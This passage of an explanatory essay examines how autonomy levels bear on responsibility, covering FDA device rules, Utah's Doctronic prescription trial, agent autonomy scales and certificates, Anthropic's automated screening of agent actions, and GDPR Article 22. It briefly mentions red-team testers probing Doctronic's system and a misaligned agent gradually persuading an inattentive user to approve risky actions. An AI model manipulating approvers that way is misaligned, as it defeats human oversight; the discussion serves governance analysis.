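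The successor document, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), has no comparable grid. IMDRF (2024) presented the project as an addition to the 2014 concepts, and APACMed (2025), an Asia-Pacific medical technology trade association, uses the two documents together. The newer one focuses on describing a product and its intended use accurately before anyone assesses its risk. As DLA Piper (2024) explained when the draft came out, medical software often harms people indirectly, by giving wrong information that leads someone to take the wrong action. The final version adds that makers should reassess the risk as they update the software, according to RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists. It also warns against using the document as a checklist.

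The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, returned to a grid in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. One axis is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and the other is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, although the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor" to it.

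These examples suggest that the FDA is looking at what an output leads people to do, whatever its label. But the agency has not adopted the grid. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the paper as a request for comments, with no change of policy. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also points out that nobody yet knows how the grid would relate to the three risk classes that already determine how the FDA regulates a device.

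### Advice that escapes device regulation

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device at all. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and it has four conditions. The maker must intend the software:

- not to analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity;
- to display, analyse or print medical information;
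- to support a health professional or give that person recommendations;
- to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a full transcript. To satisfy the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in tests. The output should also alert the doctor to anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA does not accept that a doctor can review advice independently in an emergency, because there is unlikely to be time.

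The 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options, even when only one made sense. The FDA now says that it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA kept its reading of the statute, so this software is still legally a device rather than exempt. The FDA also did not define "clinically appropriate".

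The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. It will not regulate a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The program's role is the same in both cases, but the doctor has much less time to think in the second.

In the new guidance, the FDA considers urgency mainly under the independent-review condition, along with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. One old article is weak evidence for a rule this important, although the concern may still be right.

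A bigger weakness is that the exemption depends on what the maker intends and provides, regardless of how doctors use the software. If a doctor with ten minutes per patient follows every recommendation without opening the explanation, that does not make the software a device. The exemption removes the regulator's check because doctors are expected to check the recommendations themselves, but nobody has to show that they do.

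The rule on images and signals depends little on a program's role. A program that only measures a nodule on a scan is a device, even if a radiologist checks every measurement. So whether a program is regulated or exempt doesn't determine whether it is autonomous or advisory.

### IDx-DR and the maker's liability

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best when it starts early, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, lets family doctors' clinics test for this damage. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a specialist having to look at the photographs. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

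The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system to make a diagnostic decision of this kind without a clinician interpreting the image. The trial supporting the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of the patients who had more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared about 91% of those who did not.

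In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical systems are in the best position to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and must accept it. Under the policy, developers should also carry medical liability insurance and state in their agreements with users that they accept this liability. Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance, and its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous AI should be responsible for its diagnoses.

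The argument is persuasive in this case. A family doctor uses IDx-DR because they can't reliably read a retinal photograph, so they could hardly have spotted the mistake. The maker made the design choices and can correct a fault everywhere, like the company behind a Level 3 driving feature. It can also spread the cost of claims across all its customers, and it has a commercial reason to accept liability, as Mercedes does with Drive Pilot.

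Abràmoff's argument for the maker's responsibility covers only correct use of the system. A clinic that tested patients outside the authorised group, or lost the referral letter, would still be responsible for that.

Accepting liability for misdiagnosis has a less clear meaning when a system performs exactly as the FDA expected. If IDx-DR detects 87% of cases, about one patient in eight with the disease gets a false all-clear. The AMA's wording appears to cover those patients. But in an ordinary negligence claim, a maker that disclosed the error rate and met it would have a good defence, just as a careful doctor is not negligent every time they miss a diagnosis. Unless the maker promises to compensate for every miss, it may have agreed only to be the party that patients sue.

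Under the revised Appendix S, a system that recommends a referral appears to be Level I, at which a doctor must use their own judgement to accept or reject the recommendation. The family doctor may have a good reason to reject it, such as knowing that the patient saw a specialist last week, but they have almost no basis for disagreeing with the system about the retina itself.

The AMA represents doctors, who gain if makers pay. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that other healthcare providers made a similar case to the FDA about generative AI devices in October 2026. They want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of a model's general performance, but the doctor may be much better placed to judge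 whether its advice suits a particular patient.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a 12-month trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The trial runs under a state programme that can temporarily waive certain rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* presented the trial as a way to improve care, strengthen providers' capacity and reduce costs.

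The state allows Doctronic's system only to renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Before each renewal, it must verify the medication, ask about side effects and allergies, look for drug interactions and assess whether the treatment still works. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

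What the physicians review depends on the phase of the trial, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The last column of the table compares each phase with Appendix S, which the state did not use.

| Phase | Physicians' review | Closest level in Appendix S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Level I |
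| 2 | Soon after the AI issues the prescription | Level II if the physician can still stop it, otherwise Level III |
| 3 | A random sample | Level III |

The same software can therefore move from recommending to acting without a change to its code. Law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes an autonomous system that can legally issue routine refills, but in Phase 1 a physician authorises each one. At least on paper, these physicians have more influence than the publicity implied, unlike the bank clerk in the loan example, who had less than the policy implied.

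In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the trial and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the trial immediately. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable answer for Phase 1, but the board was worried about the AI authorising refills without enough oversight, which could happen in Phase 3.

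The state published an update about three months into the trial, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The trial was still in Phase 1, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and a physician had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, although the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

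These results are encouraging, but they come from a short period in which physicians could stop any bad renewal. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but this is also weak evidence, because planning treatment is a different task from renewing a prescription and the system and a physician can agree on a wrong plan.

The agreement rates from the trial itself are also hard to interpret, because the physicians are approving renewals that the AI has already prepared. If they tend to accept its answers, agreement will be high even when the AI makes mistakes, and the state could take that as a reason to reduce the review. It would be better for some physicians to decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

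Both the AI and a remote physician may also lack information. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but the system cannot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the trial. The memorandum compares the benefits of access with the information that American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is sensible because a busy clinic may also renew lisinopril without taking any measurements.

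Press reports at the launch said Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering the AI system. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Its section on the company's obligations requires adequate financial resources but does not mention insurance or the liability of the physicians who review renewals. Doctronic must also protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims arising from the company's work.

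Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against the company but gain no new ones. Someone harmed by a bad renewal would still need grounds for a claim, such as negligence, and in Phase 1 Doctronic could reply that a physician had approved the prescription. By Phase 3 it usually could not, so the company's legal exposure should grow as physicians review less. This is roughly what supporters of role-based responsibility want, and it works here because the state wrote the phases down in advance and receives monthly reports on them.

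### Output a doctor cannot check

The AMA's liability policy singles out autonomous systems. Critics of the assistive label object that it can leave a doctor responsible for output that the doctor can check no better than the family doctor could check IDx-DR's output.

In 2025, the AMA gave an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an ECG as an example of an assistive system. Such algorithms can detect signs of a weakly pumping heart that a cardiologist may not be able to see in the trace. The doctor has to interpret the output but cannot check whether it is right by reading the ECG again. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty must be achievable with the support available, and a duty to verify this output does not meet that standard.

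One reply is that doctors already depend on results they can't verify. Nobody expects a doctor to repeat a laboratory's potassium test, and negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a doctor who reasonably relied on a sound program should not be liable just because it was wrong. This is a good answer in principle, but the doctor may still have to defend a lawsuit, and it doesn't settle how jurors would see the case. The comparison is also imperfect, because the laboratory is responsible for its own result, while calling a program assistive makes interpretation the doctor's job.

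Another reply is that the doctor can check the patient instead of the algorithm. If the ECG program gives a warning, an ultrasound scan will show how well the heart is pumping. This exposes false alarms, but it doesn't help a patient whose weak heart the program missed, because no warning appears and the doctor has no reason to order the scan.

Device regulation offers some protection as well. If a doctor can't review the basis of a recommendation, the software does not qualify for the exemption, and the FDA can demand evidence from its maker. As the law firm WSGR notes, the agency also recognises in its discussion paper that purely informational output can carry significant risk if users cannot judge whether it is correct. Evidence requirements reduce errors, but they don't compensate patients harmed by the errors that remain.

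Patients can also sue the maker of an assistive product, claiming that it was defective. In many American states, however, a maker can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. The doctor's presence may therefore weaken the claim against the maker even when the doctor could not have spotted the error.

This gives makers a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge, much as a car company may prefer to call a capable feature Level 2. Appendix S makes this harder in one respect, because the AMA's panel reviews the category an applicant proposes. But the maker designs the output and can leave out the final conclusion so that a doctor has to supply it.

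The objection applies to output that a doctor has no practical way to check, but not to all assistive software. A radiologist, for example, can look at the area that a program has marked on a mammogram. It would be fairer to hold the doctor responsible only for what they could have checked in the time available, and the maker responsible for the rest. With the ECG algorithm, the doctor would be responsible for ignoring a warning, and the maker would be responsible if the algorithm failed to give a warning when it should have.

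## AI agents and AI laboratories: levels defined by what the human still does

A retinal screening program and a motorway driving feature each perform one task. An AI agent may summarise reports and later edit a company's database, so there is no single task to divide between human and machine the way SAE divided driving.

Some researchers grade agents by how much they can do. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from SAE's. A system at Level 1 can do a single automated task, at Level 2 a range of them, and at Level 5 every task without oversight or control. Such a scale mixes an agent's abilities with the amount of supervision it gets. A user may have much more to answer for with a very able agent that asks before every step than with a simple one that runs unattended. A scale meant to help allocate responsibility should therefore start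 from the user's part in the work.

### One research report at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, University of Washington researchers Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels of autonomy after the role the user plays at each. They illustrate every level with an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user always makes the same request, for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Only the agent's design changes from level to level.

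At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who breaks the request into parts and does most of the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. It may propose an action but cannot carry it out until the user approves. The user keeps full control, and Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes expert work.

At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, the agent reads the reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The agent now has its own tasks and may not always be available on demand. But the user can still change anything it writes and take over its work at any time, for example if it starts inventing references.

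A Level 3 user is a *consultant* and may no longer be able to take over or edit the agent's output directly. The agent plans and carries out the work. It asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. If the user wants to see the research questions before data analysis begins, they have to tell the agent, which then rewrites its plan. The user can also pause the agent and ask it to redo a step.

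At Level 4 the user is an *approver*. Before the work starts, they can specify which actions need their approval. The agent shows them its plan without asking for comments, then contacts them only when it cannot get past an obstacle or needs approval for something consequential. It chooses the datasets itself. It asks the user for an access key to an analysis tool, and finds another method if they have none. It proposes a casual report in bullet points and asks the user to confirm the format. The user can reject the format, but no longer has a regular say in the content.

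At Level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent chooses the questions, analyses the data and delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log, but their only control is an emergency stop switch. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think such agents might be justified where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

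Feng and colleagues do not attach liability to these levels, but someone could. Suppose the report contains a false figure because of an unsuitable dataset. The operator and the collaborator analysed the data themselves and were well placed to notice the problem. The consultant could have asked about the dataset. The approver agreed to a format and supplied a key, but nobody asked them about the dataset, and the observer had no say in how the report was produced. At all five levels, though, the user decides what to do with the finished report, including whether to check the figure before sending it to a client.

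The definition of "user" causes a further difficulty because it includes any human or AI that makes the initial request. A chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent is that agent's user, so an agent's "approver" may be other software. In a chain of agents, one agent's level therefore does not establish that a person is supervising, and a court would have to follow the chain back to find a human.

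### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and that it does not simply rise with capability. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

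If this is right, a developer cannot excuse a harmful unsupervised action by saying that better models inevitably need less supervision, because somebody decided to let the agent act without asking and could have decided otherwise. That decision is a strong reason to hold the developer at least partly responsible for harm at the higher levels.

Feng and colleagues accept, however, that capability can influence autonomy, and the influence is probably strong in practice. Customers soon tire of an agent that stops to ask questions when its answers are nearly always right, so its developer will be under pressure to remove the questions. Users and deployers can also change the level. Some coding agents let the user turn off approval requests, and an employer may set the permissions for its whole staff. In such cases, the developer's original design only partly explains the level.

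### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make the developer's choice visible to others. A third party, such as a government agency, a non-profit evaluator or a company, would issue a certificate stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and working environment.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. The agent's metadata would include the certificate so that other developers and agents could read it.

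Certificates of an agent's autonomy level could help people decide which agents to combine. A group made up entirely of Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Evaluators could also use certificates to decide what to examine. They might focus on long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5, and on whether the agent asks for help at the right time at Levels 2 and 3.

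A certificate would put the stated role in writing and have an outsider check it, which is more than SAE's scheme does. But it would only limit how independently an agent acts, not show that the agent is safe at that level. It would also be hard to keep current. A new tool for editing a database, or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, could invalidate it and require the developer to get the agent certified again. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but companies change their agents often, and a small change to an agent's instructions may greatly change when it asks for permission.

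### Adding help until the agent passes

An issuer needs a way to test an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which a human or another AI agent stands by to help. The evaluators set a pass mark and first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it is at Level 5. If it fails, the helper gives simple approvals and rejections in the next round, as a Level 4 user would, and then offers the kind of advice a Level 3 user gives. The help increases until the agent passes, and the evaluators use the helper's records to settle the level. Identifying a Level 1 agent takes five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

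An agent's level depends heavily on the pass mark. For example, an agent might complete 70% of its tasks alone, 82% with approvals and 91% with advice. It would be at Level 5 if the pass mark were 70%, Level 4 if it were 80% and Level 3 if it were 90%.

A more serious problem is that Feng and colleagues' test measures a good deal of capability, although they criticise the usual benchmarks for measuring capability instead of autonomy. Putting a better model in the same agent could raise its level even if it asks for help just as often. And an agent that never consults anyone and is usually wrong would fail the unassisted round, so it could not be certified at Level 5 even though it acts with no human involvement. Certification surely ought to flag such an agent.

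Reading an agent's code avoids this problem, because the code can show whether the agent has to stop for approval, however well it performs. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) pilots this approach on a selection of agent applications, using a taxonomy based on AutoGen, a toolkit for building agents. Inspecting code is cheaper than a full trial and avoids the risks of running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. An issuer would probably want to inspect the code to see what the user can do, and also run a trial to see what the agent needs from them.

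### When one click separates two levels

Feng and colleagues concede that Level 4 and Level 5 agents can pose similar risks, which matters a great deal for responsibility. They note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind set some risk thresholds by whether a system can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as generating its own revenue. Under such a threshold, a Level 5 agent that earns money alone may count as more dangerous than a Level 4 agent that fails to, even if the Level 4 agent would succeed once its user gave "a simple approval".

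They offer this as a reason to study autonomy in finer detail than pass or fail, but it is also a reason to be wary of basing liability on their levels. A developer could add an approval button that turns the user from an observer into an approver, giving the user a share of the responsibility while leaving the agent about as dangerous as before. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at Level 4, and add that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Experiments are needed to find out how carefully people read such requests.

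Some approvals provide protection. A user who sees an unfamiliar payee's name and the amount, and has time to think, has a good chance of stopping a fraudulent payment. The user in the research example, who confirms that a report will have bullet points, has no such chance to catch a bad dataset. Both are approvers at Level 4, so anyone allocating blame would need to know, besides the level, what the user approved and what the screen showed them.

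### Carrying the British vehicle model over to agents

An early attempt to connect levels of agent autonomy with liability came from Smakman, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a workshop paper that used the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as its case study. They called their scale a preliminary step towards legal categories for agents. A policy brief based on this work, Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), sets out how liability would move:

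| Level | The agent | Who would bear liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Does narrow tasks under substantial oversight | Largely the user |
| 3–4 | Makes more advanced decisions | Begins to move to developers and integrators |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human intervention | Developers and providers bear more |

The principle is that liability should follow control, because a user who can no longer oversee an agent cannot prevent the harm it causes, whereas its developer may be able to. Interface wants courts to use the levels when deciding what counts as reasonable care, which for a user might mean configuring the agent properly and for a developer might mean building in safeguards against misuse. It also recommends logs of agents' actions, and insurance under which insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

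The principle is sound, but the brief makes British law look more gradual than it is by describing the Act as using a classification based on levels of autonomy. The Act has one main boundary, between a car that is driving itself under an authorisation and one that is not, and a person's immunity depends on which side of it they were on. Interface's Levels 3 and 4 have no such boundary, so a victim harmed by a Level 3 agent would learn from the level only that responsibility has begun to shift.

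Interface acknowledges that vehicles differ from agents in having a physical body and a narrower scope. The brief understates the importance of scope, because the British scheme relies on a bounded operating domain, which each authorisation must specify. An agent with a web browser can reach almost any site, with no equivalent of a motorway exit to mark where its authority ends.

A company can build a boundary of this kind for its own systems. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts SAE's levels to corporate software. It replaces the car's operating domain with the limits of a written policy, and the safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. At its Level 3, software carries out acts of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision and refers anything outside its domain to a human. At Level 4, it may also carry out highly important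 acts, within a bounded domain and subject to a rule on reversibility. This is a good design for an accounts department, but it is much less useful for a general-purpose agent that acts on other people's websites and may do things that can't be reversed, such as revealing a confidential email to a stranger.

Agents also have no equivalent of type approval, the official check that a vehicle model meets the rules before it goes on the road, or of the further British test for self-driving. Outside regulated fields such as medicine, no authority generally judges whether an agent is fit to do a particular job unsupervised. Unlike a car, an agent is also unfinished when it reaches the customer, who may connect new tools or write new instructions. An autonomy certificate could partly make up for the lack of official approval, but it would have no legal effect unless a legislature or a contract gave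 it one.

An agent's task can also change mid-run. Driving is the same task after 50 kilometres, but an agent that starts by reading about the economy may go on to run code, open an account or email a researcher for data. A user who agreed to let it read has not clearly agreed to the rest. An agent might also advise at one step and decide at the next, so the level assigned at the start could be out of date when something goes wrong.

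The law could require a real handover, with time to read and think, more readily for agents than for cars, because most agents can stop and wait for an answer without causing much trouble. A car at motorway speed cannot wait ten minutes for a person to respond. Stopping an agent can still cause problems, for example when it is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system.

The authorised self-driving entity may be the part of the British Act most worth copying. Interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which different companies supply the model, the connecting software and the interface, and agents may pass work to other agents. The Act deals with a similar supply chain by making one named company responsible for how the car drives. A legislature could require the same for agents without first deciding how many levels of autonomy there are.

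### What governments have done so far

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what their agents can do, keep people meaningfully accountable and set points at which a human must approve an agent's actions. The framework does not attach legal duties to numbered levels of autonomy.

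The EU's AI Act is binding, but it has no numbered levels either. It recognises that AI systems vary in autonomy, which it describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" (quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*). Most of its duties depend on what a system is for and whether a company is the provider or the deployer, but the human oversight a high-risk system needs also depends on its autonomy, its risks and its context of use. This seems wiser than tying duties to a scale for agents now, because the scales are so unsettled, though it leaves companies less certain about what they have to do.

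### A scale for AI research

AI companies also grade their systems' roles to track how much AI research is automated. Many forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate sharply if AI can do all of that research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, proposes a way to measure how close AI is to doing so. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but it is too vague for this purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

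Epoch AI instead listed over 60 tasks at a leading AI company, in six categories that follow the research cycle. One of them is monitoring a training run and catching problems as they arise. It then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | AI's part in the task | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used, or adds nothing | Does the task |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
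| 2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous: does the task from end to end | Has little or no involvement |

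The lower ratings mostly describe how useful AI is, and the higher ones describe who is in charge. This is reasonable for tracking automation, because a tool has to become useful before anyone puts it in charge. Epoch AI says the ratings are quite subjective and invites others to find better methods. It also warns that future AI systems might do research in ways that a list of human tasks would miss.

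Epoch AI's "leads" is also broader than Feng's "approver", since the human still corrects the work as it goes along. The number 4 in fact has a different meaning in each of the main scales:

| Scale | What happens at Level 4 |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer suggests one option and the human decides |
| SAE | The car drives within set conditions and can stop safely without a human |
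| Feng and colleagues | The agent does the work and contacts the user only about obstacles and approvals |
| Epoch AI | AI does most of the task while a human supervises, corrects and approves |

A contract that promises "Level 4 autonomy" without naming the scale could therefore lead to an expensive argument.

### Why Anthropic reports how much Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to report on its own research. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic made these estimates itself, using ratings from its own models.

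Days before Anthropic published its measurements, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. A coordinated slowdown needs measurements that every company can make, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other laboratories could use them. The company is concerned that AI will move from collaborating to leading, and start making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic also argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing down. A scale from an outside group suits this purpose better than one Anthropic invented itself.

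The 26% figure measures the pace of automation. It does not make Claude responsible for a quarter of the research and Anthropic for only the rest. Anthropic is both provider and deployer here, so there is no separate customer to share the blame. The figure also does not show who approved a particular experiment. If an agent damaged an outside company's systems during a task that Claude "led", that company would need to know who gave the agent access and what checks were in place.

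About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. People could not have read a billion requests, so the screening must be largely automatic. At this scale, people mostly design the screen, decide what it should block and investigate what it catches. None of the five user roles describes that job well, but the people who do it may have more influence over the outcome than any individual approver.

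Outsiders can check little of this so far. Anthropic gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

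OpenAI describes its systems' role with a job title. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The job title is vaguer than Epoch AI's ratings, but OpenAI also lists what people still do. They choose what to research and which ideas and results to pursue, and they have the final say on expanding, pausing or releasing a system. For accountability, that list is more useful than a percentage because it identifies decisions that somebody at the company should be able to explain. It would be even more useful if OpenAI named the position responsible for each decision.

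## Legal tests for when a system decides rather than advises

A loan applicant gets no list of the decisions that people at the bank still make, and may never learn whether a clerk or a program refused the application. This makes it appealing to base responsibility on the program's influence and the stakes, whatever bank policy calls the program.

Several legislatures have written a version of this view into law. Legislators defined the stakes by listing the decisions that matter most, such as loans, jobs and housing. They found a system's influence on those decisions much harder to define, and the same software can legally count as a decision-maker in Colorado but only as an aid in California.

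### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known test is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

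An organisation may make such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The organisation must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

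Read literally, the word "solely" lets a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which say that a token gesture is not enough and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines do not bind courts, but some courts have reasoned the same way. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

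### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) case usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman whose loan application a lender rejected after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions.

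She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and she then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a credit score is already an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU applied three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

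The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly because the regulation's preamble says a decision may include a "measure". It held that calculating the probability that someone will repay can count as a decision.

The CJEU dealt with the automated processing condition in one paragraph. SCHUFA's scoring is *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as automated in its question.

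The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the applicant's score is too low. Such a score significantly affects the applicant, even though the bank rather than the company that produced the score sends the refusal. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself an automated decision.

The court also gave a practical reason. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could not get one from the lender either, because the lender generally doesn't know how the score works. Article 22 would then fail to protect her in the situation its drafters had in mind.

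SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The most likely was a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that court to decide the question. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), by the law firm Bristows, points out that the judgment extends Article 22 to service providers that produce scores, and that the article is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

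### An adviser to one bank and a decider for another

The CJEU treated the scoring itself as the decision. No human was involved at that stage, so "solely" was easy to satisfy, and the court did not examine what the lender's staff did with the score. The ruling changes little for a bank that scores applicants itself and has a clerk approve each refusal in four seconds. Whether that approval makes the refusal a human decision is still a separate question.

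The judgment makes a scoring agency's stated role almost irrelevant. SCHUFA described itself as a supplier of information, but the CJEU looked at what happened to people with low scores. An agency's role now depends on how each customer uses its scores. If one bank refuses everybody below a cut-off and another treats the same score as one item in a long interview, the agency would be making automated decisions about the first bank's applicants and advising on the second's, with identical software.

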